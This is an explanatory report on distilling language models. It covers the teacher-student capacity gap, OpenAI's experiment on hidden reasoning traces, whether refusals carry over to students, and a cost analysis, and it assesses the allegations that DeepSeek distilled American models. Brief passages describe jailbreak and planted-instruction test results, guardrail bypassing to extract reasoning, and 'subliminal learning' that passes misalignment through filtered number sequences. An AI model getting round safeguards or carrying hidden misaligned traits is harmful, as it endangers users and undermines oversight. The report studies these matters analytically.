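$$L_S=L_T+\frac{1}{L_T^{c_0}}\left(1+\left(\frac{L_T}{\tilde L_S\,d_1}\right)^{1/f_1}\right)^{-c_1f_1}\left(\frac{A}{N_S^{\alpha'}}+\frac{B}{D_S^{\beta'}}\right)^{\gamma'}$$

The formula starts with the teacher's loss, and everything after the plus sign is how far the student falls short of the teacher. The last bracket shrinks as the student gets larger or receives more data, so a student with unlimited size and data would match its teacher. The middle part makes the shortfall also depend on how good a learner the teacher was relative to the student, because it includes $\tilde L_S$, the loss the same student would have reached by ordinary pretraining on the same number of tokens. The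 remaining letters are positive constants fitted to the experiments.

The shortfall grows as the teacher improves. To see the consequence in a simplified version with invented numbers, suppose $L_S=L_T+K/L_T^4$, where $K$ is 20 for a small student and 5 for a large one.

| Teacher's loss | Small student's loss | Large student's loss |
|---|---|---|
| 3.0 (weak teacher) | 3.25 | 3.06 |
| 2.5 | 3.01 | 2.63 |
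| 2.2 | 3.05 | 2.41 |
| 2.0 (strong teacher) | 3.25 | 2.31 |

The large student keeps improving as its teacher does, but the small student does best with a mid-strength teacher and ends up no better with the strongest teacher than with the weakest. Researchers call this the capacity gap. Busbridge and colleagues found that the more capable the teacher was, the further each student's predictions were from its teacher's. Eventually the student lost more from this poorer imitation than it gained from the teacher's better predictions.

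*Towards the Law of Capacity Gap in Distilling Language Models* (2023) had earlier proposed that the best size of teacher depends only on the size of the student. To find this relationship, the researchers cut a teacher down to make a student, distilled the teacher into the student, and repeated this at several sizes. Busbridge and colleagues found that the teacher's size and training data affect the student only through the teacher's loss, so two teachers of different sizes but equal loss should teach equally well.

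The formula predicts losses to within about 1%, but it cannot reproduce the cases where a student ended up with a lower loss than its teacher, because it always adds a positive amount to the teacher's loss. It also applies only indirectly to unauthorised distillation. The students in these experiments learned from the teacher's full probabilities from the start of pretraining, whereas an API customer usually fine-tunes a finished base model on text. The formula also predicts loss on web text, which is different from the ability to solve a hard problem.

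Results from text-only distillation are mixed. Guha and colleagues got a better student from QwQ-32B than from the higher-scoring DeepSeek-R1, as the capacity gap would suggest. However, QwQ-32B and their student both belong to Alibaba's Qwen family, so QwQ's writing may have been easier for the student to learn. Muennighoff and colleagues got higher scores from R1's traces than from Gemini's. A distiller therefore has to try several teachers, though choosing one that is too strong is less of a concern when the student is large.

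Busbridge and colleagues also compared distillation with ordinary pretraining. Developers had reported mixed results. Google's Gemma and Nvidia's Minitron models had benefited from distillation during pretraining, for example, but another team had found that it produced less capable models. The new experiments showed that ordinary pretraining always catches up if the student has enough data or computing power, though larger students need more of either. They also showed that if a developer must train a teacher just to make one student, training the student directly is more efficient. Distillation has an advantage only when the teacher already exists or has other uses. For a developer that distils a foreign company's model, the teacher already exists.

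### OpenAI's study of exact reasoning traces

Hiding the reasoning trace can reduce what a distiller learns only if the trace teaches something the visible output does not. Anthropic regards transcripts of Claude's reasoning as the most valuable data for distillers, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude* (2026). On 20 November 2026 OpenAI published the results of an internal experiment on this question.

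OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* describes an experiment measuring how much additional cyber capability a teacher's exact reasoning traces transfer to a student. Every training run started from the same pretrained student and used the teacher's work on programming and defensive cybersecurity. In the baseline condition, the student learned from what users can normally see: the teacher's final responses, summaries of its reasoning, and its interactions with software tools. In the other condition, the student had access to the exact reasoning traces. OpenAI tested the students after supervised fine-tuning and again after further reinforcement learning.

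After fine-tuning, the student trained on exact traces usually did better than the one trained on visible content. OKDIARIO's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos*, a detailed account in a Spanish newspaper, reports that after reinforcement learning, the student with exact traces did better only with the largest amount of computation OpenAI tested, and worse with less. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks* describes the same result more favourably, saying that the advantage persisted at higher inference budgets (more computation per answer). O’Shei (2026), in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, omits the reversal and reports only that the students with exact traces did better after fine-tuning and "lightweight" reinforcement learning.

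These three accounts report which student was ahead in each condition, but not by how much. The lead could have been one percentage point or twenty. Without that figure, nobody can judge how much hiding the traces protects a provider.

The length of the traces may explain the reversal. Griot, Scotti and Abraham (2026) note in *Compress-Distill* that long traces encourage students to write at length. They collected about 283,000 correct traces from each of two open-weight teachers, Qwen3.5-397B and gpt-oss-120B, then used other models to shorten the traces to 8.6% to 21% of their original length. Students trained on the shortened traces wrote answers 3 to 19 times shorter than students trained on the originals. If OpenAI's student also learned to reason at length, a small budget could have cut it off before it finished, while the student trained on summaries had learned to be brief. This is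 a guess, and OpenAI's experiment used different models and tasks.

Both students in OpenAI's experiment started from the same pretrained model, so differences in pretraining cannot explain the result. But exact traces are usually much longer than summaries, so the student that received them may also have trained on more text, which could explain some of its lead after fine-tuning. The baseline student also learned from the teacher, so the difference between the two students measures what the hidden trace adds, not how much cyber capability distillation transfers in total. That total could be large even if the trace adds little.

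OpenAI also has an interest in the answer, since it hides its models' reasoning and wants governments to treat distillation as a security problem. To its credit, it reported the reversal, which weakens its own argument, but it still concludes that protecting the reasoning can limit the transfer of cyber capability. The evidence favours that conclusion for a distiller with a lot of computing power. For one who has to run the student with little computing power, the same experiment suggests that visible outputs may be just as good or better.

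Outsiders cannot repeat the study exactly because they do not have the traces. They could run a similar one with an open-weight teacher such as R1, whose traces are public, by training one student on the traces and another on summaries of them. Until someone does, OpenAI's result is best treated as a reason to expect an effect, but how large it is and how widely it holds are unknown.

### Whether safeguards pass to the student

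Providers argue that a student can gain a model's abilities without its safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a brief from an industry body whose founders include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, warns that copying capabilities without the matching safety measures increases the risk of misuse. OpenAI gives the example of a distilled model that helps with a cyberattack when the original would have refused.

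Part of this claim is true by construction, because a provider's safeguards include software around the model, such as classifiers that block dangerous prompts and systems that look for suspicious accounts. A student cannot learn this software from text, and even a complete copy of the model's weights would not include it.

The provider trains refusals into the model, so they appear in its outputs, and a student trained on many of them would probably learn to refuse. But a distiller usually asks only for useful work, and filtering tends to discard any refusal as a failed response. As OpenAI points out, the distiller doesn't have to ask for anything forbidden either. The skills needed to find and fix a flaw in a program overlap with those needed to exploit it, so ordinary programming answers can teach both. The teacher would refuse a harmful request, but if nobody makes one during collection,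 the student never sees the refusal.

Yu and colleagues tested something similar with political censorship. They wrote 76 questions that are sensitive in China, each with a matched control, and had four judges score the answers. DeepSeek V4 Flash was 45 points more censored on the sensitive questions than on the controls. The American models trained on its outputs stayed at the level of the untouched base model, even though they had improved at finance. Censorship differs from refusing to help with a cyberattack, but both are trained habits of declining certain subjects, and neither would come up much in financial reasoning.

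A teacher's safeguards can carry over to the student under other conditions. Gudibande and colleagues found that their imitation models produced less toxic language than the base models did. They had trained them on ordinary conversations with ChatGPT, which was polite and cautious throughout. The difference from the finance experiment would be expected if students learn whatever behaviour the examples contain.

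### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Students learn only what the examples visibly contain, with one known exception. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues instructed a GPT-4.1 nano model to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They filtered the output so that only numbers remained and fine-tuned another copy of GPT-4.1 nano on them. When asked for its favourite animal, the student chose owls about 12% of the time before the training and more than 60% of the time after it.

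The researchers repeated this with a teacher they had made misaligned by training it to write insecure code. They again had it produce numbers, and removed ones with bad associations, such as 666. Students trained on the remaining numbers gave misaligned answers to nearly 10% of open-ended questions, including recommendations of violence. Students trained on numbers from ordinary teachers did so less than 1% of the time. The effect also appeared when the teachers wrote code or reasoning traces instead of numbers.

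The effect depended on the two models having the same origin. Numbers from GPT-4.1 nano did not reliably transfer traits to a Qwen model, or the other way round. A short calculation shows why a shared origin matters. Suppose both models start from the same parameters, and training then moves the teacher a small distance $\varepsilon$ in some direction $u$, which might be the direction of loving owls. Let $J$ be the matrix describing how small changes in the parameters change the outputs on some set of prompts. The teacher's outputs now differ from the student's by about $\varepsilon Ju$. If the student takes a small training step to reduce the squared difference, with a learning rate $\eta$, its parameters move by

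$$\Delta=\eta\,\varepsilon\,J^{\top}Ju,\qquad\text{so}\qquad u\cdot\Delta=\eta\,\varepsilon\,\lVert Ju\rVert^2\ \ge 0$$

The last quantity cannot be negative, so whatever the prompts are about, the step never moves the student away from the teacher's direction and usually moves it closer. Cloud and colleagues prove a more general version. The argument does not apply when the models start from different parameters, because the direction that corresponds to "owls" in one model has no particular meaning in the other.

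This limits how much subliminal learning can matter in the disputes between American and Chinese companies. If a Chinese developer distils Claude into its own base model, the student and Claude have different bases, so Claude's hidden faults and its caution should not pass to the student through unrelated data. The finance experiment fits this, since its teacher was a DeepSeek model and its students had an American base. The risk is greater when a company distils one of its own models into another from the same base, because filtering the text may not remove an unwanted trait.

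### Where weak safeguards come from

US officials and companies often cite Chinese models' weak safeguards as a danger of distillation, and there is good evidence that some of these safeguards are weak. In an evaluation published in September 2025, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested DeepSeek's models with a common jailbreaking technique, a way of wording prompts to get round a model's refusals. DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American reference models. Agents built on R1-0528 were also, on average, 12 times as likely as agents built on American frontier models to follow malicious instructions planted in their tasks.

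CAISI later evaluated Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking and found heavy censorship when the model answered in Chinese but relatively little in English, Spanish or Arabic. This is less informative about whether the model refuses dangerous requests. The Tribune reports that CAISI, the US centre now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, assessed GLM-5.3 as the most cyber-capable open-weight model so far, able to build complete exploits. Anthropic alleges that the Chinese company Zhipu extracted cyber capabilities from leading American models to make GLM-5.3. The centre's finding is about what the model can do, so it does not confirm Anthropic's account of where the ability came from or the claim that distillation weakened the model's safeguards.

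None of these evaluations could separate the effect of distillation from the developer's other decisions. CAISI compared finished models from different companies, which differed in their base models, safety training and much else. To isolate the effect, researchers would have to train two copies of the same student, one on data from a teacher and the other on equally useful data from another source, give both the same safety training, and compare their refusals.

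Distillation can damage safeguards that a student already has. *The Hidden Risks of Large Reasoning Models* (Zhou et al., 2025) found that models DeepSeek had distilled from R1 were less safe than the safety-trained models they started from. But R1 was a teacher with weak safeguards, and other kinds of fine-tuning can have the same effect. Qi, Zeng and colleagues showed in 2023 that fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless instructions could weaken a model's refusals. Lu reports that training a model on new knowledge degraded behaviour it had learned in post-training, and that on-policy distillation restored it.

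A developer can therefore repair the damage, or add safeguards that the student never had. It can train the student on examples of refusals, either its own or the teacher's, and if it serves the model through its own API, it can run classifiers around it. Google distils its Gemini Flash models from larger ones and still applies its own safeguards to them. Distillation is also common among American developers of open-weight models, so if it alone made a model unsafe, the problem would be nearly universal. Interconnects reports that Nvidia distilled much of its latest Nemotron models from Chinese open-weight models, and that the Olmo models from the research institute Ai2 draw on both open and closed teachers.

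Weak safeguards in a released model are thus mainly the developer's responsibility. Distillation makes the problem worse because it can give a developer dangerous abilities sooner than its own research would have, without the original company's safety work. The developer can still do that work itself, but if it releases the model's weights, anyone who downloads them can train the refusals away.

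## What distillation costs and what it saves

Anthropic says distillation lets a competitor acquire a model's abilities at a fraction of the cost of developing them, but it does not quantify the saving. Public prices allow a rough estimate. Suppose a developer wants to turn a 32-billion-parameter base model into a reasoning model by training it on 800,000 responses of 6,000 tokens each. DeepSeek trained its own distilled models on a set of about that size. The supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025), the company's paper in *Nature*, lists 804,745 examples averaging 5,355 tokens.

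### The price of the teacher's answers

The responses total 4.8 billion tokens. Providers charge more for the tokens a model writes than for those it reads. In late November 2026, Anthropic's *Pricing* listed Claude Opus 5.5 at $20 per million output tokens, so the responses would cost $96,000. The prompts, at an assumed 300 tokens each, would add about $1,000.

The cost of distillation depends heavily on the choice of teacher. Willison (2026), a programmer who blogs about language models, records the prices of the OpenAI, Google and Moonshot models in this table.

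| Teacher | Price per million output tokens | Cost of 4.8 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra | $40 | $192,000 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, Gemini 4 Carbon (from 1 December 2026) | $20 | $96,000 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, GPT-6.2 Sol, Kimi K3.1 Pro | $10 | $48,000 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna | $0.50 | $2,400 |

Anthropic halves its prices for customers who can wait for their answers, as distillers usually can, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page lists the same discount. Prices have also fallen quickly. The same 4.8 billion tokens would cost $360,000 from Claude Opus 4.1, an older model that Anthropic still lists at $75 per million.

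Filtering responses also raises the cost. DeepSeek had its model answer each reasoning prompt several times and kept only the correct responses. A distiller who did this and kept one response in four would pay $384,000 at the Opus 5.5 price. Anthropic's output price also covers the model's reasoning, as eesel's *Claude Opus 5 pricing in 2026* (2026) notes. A customer may therefore pay for a reasoning trace that the provider hides. If the hidden reasoning were as long as the visible output, the cost would double.

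The same method can be applied to a campaign alleged in 2026 that involved 28.8 million exchanges. At an assumed 2,000 output tokens each, that is 57.6 billion tokens, which would cost about $1.2 million at $20 per million tokens, or $1.4 million at $25, the price of Opus models before Opus 5.5. The assumed length affects the estimate more than the price does. At $20 per million, 500 tokens per exchange would give about $290,000, and 10,000 would give $5.8 million. The 150,000 exchanges that Anthropic attributes to DeepSeek would have cost $6,000 at the same price and 2,000 tokens each.

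These sums leave out the text the model reads, a serious omission for programming work, where the software sends the model long files and earlier messages. Anthropic's example of an hour-long coding session has 50,000 input tokens, which cost $0.20, and 15,000 output tokens, which cost $0.30. At the same ratio of input to output, the large campaign would cost $1.9 million rather than $1.2 million, though a discount for text the model has recently read would reduce this.

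List prices may also overstate what distillers pay. In a joint advisory from September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI say that Chinese companies save money by buying premium subscriptions in bulk and sharing them among developers. A subscription has a fixed monthly price, so heavy use makes each token cheaper. The agencies do not estimate how much the companies save.

### Filtering, training and staff

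Filtering responses with a model is cheaper than having people do it. If Opus 5.5 reads every response at $4 per million tokens and writes a 200-token verdict on each, the cost is about $22,000. Claude Haiku 5.5 would do it for less than $600, though probably less well. DeepSeek had human annotators check some of its examples but did not publish the cost. An expert paid $50 an hour who spent ten minutes on each of 8,000 responses, 1% of the total, would cost about $67,000.

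A standard rule of thumb gives the computation for training:

$$\text{operations}=6\times\text{parameters}\times\text{tokens}\times\text{passes}$$

For each token, training takes about two operations (single multiplications or additions) per parameter to make a prediction and four more to calculate how to adjust the parameters. Training a 32-billion-parameter student for two passes through 4.8 billion tokens therefore takes about 1.8 × 10²¹ operations.

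DeepSeek pretrained its V3 model on Nvidia H800 chips, and its published figures imply that each chip performed about 1.23 × 10¹⁸ useful operations per hour. At that speed, the fine-tuning takes about 1,500 chip-hours, which cost about $3,000 at DeepSeek's assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour. A team that used its chips a third as efficiently would still spend less than $10,000.

Few teams get a good student model on the first attempt. Guha and colleagues needed more than 1,000 experiments, mostly on smaller datasets, to find their recipe, and DeepSeek tested its methods on a 30-billion-parameter model before training R1. The table below includes ten extra full-size runs; that number and the staff costs are assumptions.

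| Item | Assumption | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher's responses | 4.8 billion tokens at $20 per million | $96,000 |
| Filtering by a model | Opus 5.5 reads every response | $22,000 |
| Human checks | 8,000 responses, ten minutes each, $50 an hour | $67,000 |
| Final fine-tuning | 1,500 chip-hours at $2 | $3,000 |
| Failed and trial runs | Ten more runs of the same size | $30,000 |
| Staff | Five people for six months at $200,000 a year | $500,000 |
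| Base model | Free download | $0 |
| **Total** | | **$718,000** |

The teacher's responses make up about 13% of this total and staff about 70%. If the provider doubled its prices, the project would cost only about 13% more. The estimate of staff costs could easily be wrong by a factor of two, but the responses would still be a minor expense.

### The base model changes the comparison

The total is low partly because the base model is free. By the same rule, pretraining that model on an assumed 18 trillion tokens would take 6 × 32 billion × 18 trillion, or about 3.5 × 10²⁴, operations, roughly 1,900 times the computation for fine-tuning. At V3's speed and DeepSeek's assumed rental price, this would take about 2.8 million chip-hours and cost $5.6 million, excluding research and failed runs. If the developer had to pay for it, the project would cost $6.3 million instead of $718,000.

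Real projects show a similar difference. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026), a guide for governments, lists the computation used to train two models with 70 billion parameters. Training Apertus-70B on about 15 trillion tokens took about 6 million hours on Nvidia H200 chips. Llama-SEA-LION-v3-70B-IT is based on Meta's Llama. Its further training on 200 billion tokens and nearly 17 million pairs of instructions and responses took about 76,000 hours on H100 and H200 chips, roughly one-eightieth as many. Most of that saving came from Meta having already done the pretraining.

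Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, estimates that xAI used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train Grok 4, a frontier model from 2025. That is about 145 times as many as pretraining the 32-billion-parameter base took, and about 270,000 times as many as the fine-tuning took. The second ratio overstates how much computation distillation saves, because it compares one stage of making a small model with the whole training of a much larger one.

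### What DeepSeek's $5.6 million covers

The most famous cost in the public argument over distillation is the $5.576 million that DeepSeek gave for V3. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) estimated the cost of the final training run by multiplying 2.788 million H800 chip-hours by an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour. The report states that this excludes earlier research and experiments on architectures, algorithms and data. The figure also leaves out salaries and the cost of buying chips.

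The paper in *Nature* later gave a separate figure for R1, which DeepSeek built on V3's base model. That figure also covers R1-Zero, an experimental model that DeepSeek trained by reinforcement learning without first fine-tuning it on examples.

| Stage | H800 chip-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| V3: pretraining | 2,664,000 | $5,328,000 |
| V3: training on longer texts | 119,000 | $238,000 |
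| V3: post-training | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1-Zero: reinforcement learning | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| R1: creating fine-tuning data | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1: training | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| **Total** | **2,935,000** | **$5,870,000** |

The last three stages of training R1 cost $294,000 in total, on top of roughly $6 million for V3, the base model it started from. R1's own training was only about 5% of the combined cost. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* correctly includes both amounts, but some newspapers and commentators treated $294,000 as the price of a reasoning model.

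The 2.8 million chip-hours DeepSeek reported for V3 are credible. Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek R1* calculated that V3's pretraining needed about 3 × 10²⁴ operations, because V3 uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for any one token. DeepSeek's chips could have finished in the reported time by running at only 23% of their theoretical speed. Epoch AI found no evidence of underreporting and thought the cost was, if anything, high for such a model. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) used a different method and got a similar figure of 2.5 million chip-hours. But it put the cost at $2.9 million, about half of DeepSeek's figure, because it assumed cheaper computation. The cost estimate therefore depends heavily on the rental price of the chips.

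The cost also depends on what one counts. The Decoder's *Deepseek says training its R1 model cost just $294,000* reports outside estimates for V3 ranging from tens of millions to several hundred million dollars. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 chips, which would cost $61 million to buy at an assumed $30,000 each, though the company could then use them for other models. The $5.6 million is a fair estimate of the cost of the final run, but not of setting up a company that could produce V3. The gap between that figure and the outside estimates therefore need not mean that DeepSeek lied.

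The NSA, CISA and FBI call the $5.6 million figure misleading for a different reason, that it omits "the true cost of the data" DeepSeek acquired through distillation. If they mean what DeepSeek paid for the data, the omission is probably small, since even 5 billion tokens at $20 per million would add $100,000, less than 2%. They may instead mean what American companies spent to build the teacher models, which could be enormous, but DeepSeek did not pay for that. Their objection is strongest as a warning against using the $5.6 million to measure how efficiently DeepSeek does research, since some of the research behind its data may have happened elsewhere, though the agencies do not estimate how much.

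DeepSeek fine-tuned V3 on reasoning from an early model in the R1 series, and the $5.6 million excludes what the company spent making that teacher model. A reported training cost can omit the teacher's cost whether the teacher came from the same company or a competitor.

### What a distiller saves

Buying answers does not replace pretraining, so its cost should be compared with that of the post-training it does replace. R1's final post-training runs cost $294,000 in chip time, while 800,000 answers would cost $96,000 at the Opus 5.5 price. The difference is about $200,000, less than half of the assumed staff costs. But R1 dates from early 2025, and leading developers probably spend much more on post-training now. For MiniMax-M1, another Chinese model from 2025, reinforcement learning took three weeks on 512 H800 chips and cost about $530,000, according to *Buy versus Build an LLM*.

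A small model can need less computation to learn from a teacher than to learn alone. When DeepSeek trained a 32-billion-parameter model by reinforcement learning, the model made 16 attempts at each of 32 questions per step, or more than 5 million attempts over 10,000 steps. If these averaged 5,000 tokens, generating and training on them took about 6.6 × 10²¹ operations, between three and four times as many as fine-tuning in the example. The resulting model was also much weaker than the model of the same size that DeepSeek trained by distillation.

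Most of what a distiller saves lies outside the final run:

- **The search for methods.** A teacher's answers contain the results of its developer's experiments, including the ones that failed. The distiller doesn't need to find out how to produce such answers from scratch, although it must still learn how to train on them. DeepSeek and others have published many of their methods, so some of this saving is available without distillation.
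- **Expert-written data.** If experts on $50 an hour took half an hour over each of the 800,000 responses, they would cost $20 million, about 200 times the price of the teacher's. This exaggerates the saving, because a developer with a good reasoning model can generate most of its own examples. DeepSeek needed only about $10,000 of chip time to create R1's fine-tuning data, but it first had to develop a model that could write it.
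- **Task design and grading.** Suppose Opus 5.5 writes 50,000 programming tasks with tests, at 10,000 tokens each. The output costs $10,000, while specialists might need hours for every task. Grading is less of a bargain. If the same model read all 5 million attempts in DeepSeek's experiment and wrote a 200-token verdict on each, it would cost about $120,000, more than the 800,000 answers.
- **Time.** R1's two main training runs took about 198 and 80 hours, less than two weeks together. The slower work was finding out what to run, and a distiller can skip part of it.

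The time saved may matter more than the other savings to a company trying to catch up, but nobody has published a good measurement of it. The NSA, CISA and FBI say that distillation significantly shortens development and reduces spending, but they don't estimate how much time or money it saves. Just Security, a website on law and national security, notes that the gain from a distillation campaign is hard to measure from outside and probably depends on how well the developer can use the data in its own training. A developer with a weak base model or an inexperienced team could buy the same answers and save much less.

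### What a distiller must still pay for

Distillation still requires a good base model. Epoch AI argues that getting a strong, cheap and fast base such as V3 was most of the difficulty in making R1, because reinforcement learning works much better on a strong base.

A distiller that wants to compete with the best models must also pay for reinforcement learning at scale. Buying tasks and grades makes this training easier to prepare, but the student model still has to generate millions of attempts on the distiller's own chips.

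Serving users also costs money, and distillation reduces that cost only if the finished model is smaller or otherwise more efficient. A model needs about two operations per parameter for each token it handles in use, a third of what it needs in training. V3 was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so serving has taken as many operations as pretraining once the model has handled about 44 trillion tokens for users. A service that handles 120 billion tokens a day reaches that point in a year. Epoch AI points out that V3 needs about twice as many operations per token when it writes long responses, which would shorten the time to six months.

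### Whether distillation needs advanced chips

Anthropic's claim that extraction at scale requires advanced chips is hard to defend if taken literally, because the teacher model runs on the provider's chips. The distiller sends and stores text, which ordinary servers can do.

Training on the text requires suitable chips, but not many. 64 H800s could complete the 1,500 chip-hours in the example in about a day. Fine-tuning a model of V3's size on all 57.6 billion tokens from the large campaign, with two passes over the data, would take about 21,000 chip-hours at V3's pretraining speed. That is less than 1% of the chip-hours V3's pretraining took, and 512 chips could finish it in under two days. DeepSeek used 512 H800s for R1. Nvidia developed these chips for the Chinese market and, according to The Decoder, delivered them before the export restrictions took effect.

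The claim is much stronger if "extraction" includes everything needed to turn the answers into a competitive product. Pretraining V3 took about 130 times as many chip-hours as fine-tuning it on all the campaign's answers would, and reinforcement learning and serving also require chips. Export controls can therefore limit the quality of a distiller's base model, how much further it can train the student, and how many people can use the result. They do little to stop it from collecting the answers or fine-tuning a model someone else has pretrained.

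## The allegations against DeepSeek

DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 on 20 January 2025. American companies and officials have since repeatedly accused it of training on the outputs of American models. The accusations usually combine three claims: that DeepSeek's staff collected outputs, that the company trained its models on them, and that this training explains why R1 performed so well. Each claim needs different evidence. A provider's account records can show that staff collected outputs, but only DeepSeek's own records could show directly what went into a training run. Even those records would not establish how well R1 would have performed without the outputs.

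### The first accusations

Shortly after R1's release, OpenAI began raising concerns privately. It and its partner Microsoft also began investigating whether DeepSeek had obtained data without authorisation, according to a Bloomberg article in the Taipei Times. OpenAI said at the time that the two companies had been banning accounts they suspected of distillation, according to Engadget's *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns to copy American models*. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, told Fox News there was "substantial evidence" that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models.

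The companies published no account records and did not say how much DeepSeek had collected. Nolan (2025), a reporter at Fortune, pointed out that OpenAI might struggle to prove what DeepSeek had done without seeing DeepSeek's internal data.

### The House committee's report

*Moolenaar, Krishnamoorthi Unveil Explosive Report on Chinese AI Firm DeepSeek* (2025) announced a bipartisan report on the company by the House Select Committee on China on 16 April 2025. The committee thought it "highly likely" that DeepSeek had used unlawful distillation to create R1, although the rule it quoted was OpenAI's terms of use. It wrote that DeepSeek personnel had used aliases, bought dozens of accounts and hidden the payments behind a network of international banking channels.

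OpenAI made the most specific allegations. It told the committee that DeepSeek employees had bypassed its models' guardrails to extract reasoning, and had used the models to grade responses and to filter and rewrite training data. It also said that R1's reasoning resembled that of OpenAI's models in structure and phrasing, and that DeepSeek had probably also used open-weight models to make some synthetic data.

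These allegations were much more detailed than January's, but the committee kept the supporting documents in its files, so outsiders cannot check the claims. The report is also weaker as independent confirmation than its official status suggests because, as Gizmodo noted, the committee relied on testimony from OpenAI, the company making the complaint.

Mahmood (2026), a critic of DeepSeek, later told the same committee in *China's Illicit Campaign to Steal and Subvert American AI Technology* that DeepSeek's researchers had probably used only a few accounts in this first campaign, to make "a few thousand data samples". Mahmood works for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports President Trump's AI policy. His source for the number is DeepSeek's R1 paper, which describes thousands of examples used at the start of training but does not attribute them to an OpenAI model.

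### DeepSeek's reply in *Nature*

DeepSeek gave its fullest reply during peer review of *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, which *Nature* published on 17 September 2025. In the supplement, the company writes that it pretrained V3's base model only on ordinary web pages and e-books, with no synthetic data. It adds that some of those pages contained a significant number of answers generated by OpenAI's models, so the base model may have learned from them indirectly. It also says it did not intentionally add OpenAI-generated data during the cooldown, the last part of pretraining, when developers often use their best data. *Scientific American* reported that DeepSeek's researchers told the referees R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models.

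Some of the similarities OpenAI noticed may have an innocent explanation. By 2024 people had posted a lot of ChatGPT's writing online, and a model trained on those web pages could pick up ChatGPT's phrasing, or even call itself ChatGPT, even if nobody at DeepSeek had bought answers from OpenAI's models.

The denial, though, covers only pretraining data and copied reasoning examples. OpenAI had also told the House committee that DeepSeek employees used its models to grade responses and filter data, which the denial does not address. The denial also concerns only OpenAI, understandably, since Anthropic had not yet made its accusation.

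The researcher Huan Sun told Scientific American that the reply was as convincing as anything one could expect in a publication. Lewis Tunstall, a machine-learning engineer at Hugging Face, told the magazine that he could not be completely sure R1's training data contained no OpenAI examples, but he thought other laboratories' attempts to replicate the work counted in DeepSeek's favour.

Nobody outside DeepSeek can check its reply against the training data, because the company has not released the data. The computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati told Science News, for *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models doesn’t provide all the answers*, that DeepSeek "basically showed its hand" by submitting to peer review. That is fair as a description of its methods, which others can now try. But a commentary summarised in *Why Did I Criticize That AI Paper Featured on the Cover of Nature?*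 criticises DeepSeek's paper for disclosing too little about its training data, which is the subject of the dispute with OpenAI.

### OpenAI's memo and Anthropic's count

On 12 February 2026 OpenAI sent the House committee a memo titled "Updated Stakes for American-Led, Democratic AI". In it, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on what it and other American laboratories had developed. According to the Taipei Times, OpenAI said that accounts associated with DeepSeek employees had reached its models through third-party routers that masked where the requests came from, and that employees had written code to collect outputs automatically. Mahmood adds that OpenAI described "sophisticated, multi-stage pipelines" that also used its models to filter data and simulate human feedback.

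OpenAI based these claims on an internal review. Writing code to collect outputs is normal for an API customer. The masked requests are more incriminating because they suggest that the employees expected to be blocked. According to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Claims China's DeepSeek Distilled US Models to Gain an Edge*, DeepSeek and the Chinese embassy in Washington did not immediately respond to Bloomberg's questions about the memo, and OpenAI declined to comment.

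The memo is mostly about what DeepSeek did after releasing R1. Bloomberg described its subject as the training of R1's next generation. The committee's chairman, John Moolenaar, nevertheless responded that Chinese companies had "ripped off OpenAI to build DeepSeek", treating evidence of later activity as confirmation of the original charge.

Eleven days later Anthropic published the first count of DeepSeek's requests, more than 150,000 exchanges with Claude. This was less than 1% of the 16 million exchanges that Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies. The accounts it linked to DeepSeek sent synchronised traffic, shared payment methods and followed identical patterns. Anthropic says it used request metadata to trace the accounts to specific researchers at DeepSeek.

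Some of the prompts asked Claude to write out its reasoning. Others asked it to grade against a rubric, which made it the reward model for reinforcement learning. Still others asked it to rewrite politically sensitive questions, such as those about dissidents or party leaders, so that they would be safe under Chinese censorship. Anthropic thinks DeepSeek probably wanted these rewrites to train its own models to steer conversations away from such subjects.

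This is the best public evidence that DeepSeek staff collected outputs, because Anthropic ties the accounts to individual people. The prompts also suggest that the outputs were meant for training. A company might have Claude grade answers simply to test a finished model, but requests for large numbers of written-out reasoning traces are harder to explain without training. However, Anthropic did not publish the metadata or say when the exchanges took place or which versions of Claude were involved.

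The White House repeated the general accusation in an April 2026 memo by its science adviser, Michael Kratsios. PC Gamer, citing the Financial Times, quotes the memo as blaming "foreign entities, principally based in China". The Chinese embassy called the claim "pure slander".

### The dates in the September 2026 advisory

The NSA, CISA and FBI made a more specific accusation on 8 September 2026. They wrote that DeepSeek had been running an organised campaign since at least late 2024 to generate synthetic training data for its models, including R1. They listed twelve American models that they said DeepSeek had distilled "between late 2024 and mid-2025" to train R1 and V3. Most of these models were not yet public when DeepSeek released R1.

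| Model on the agencies' list | Public release | Available before R1's release? | Available by mid-2025? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | Yes | Yes |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | Yes | Yes |
| Claude 3.7 | February 2025 | No | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash previews | Spring 2025 | No | Yes |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | May 2025 | No | Yes |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | No | Borderline |
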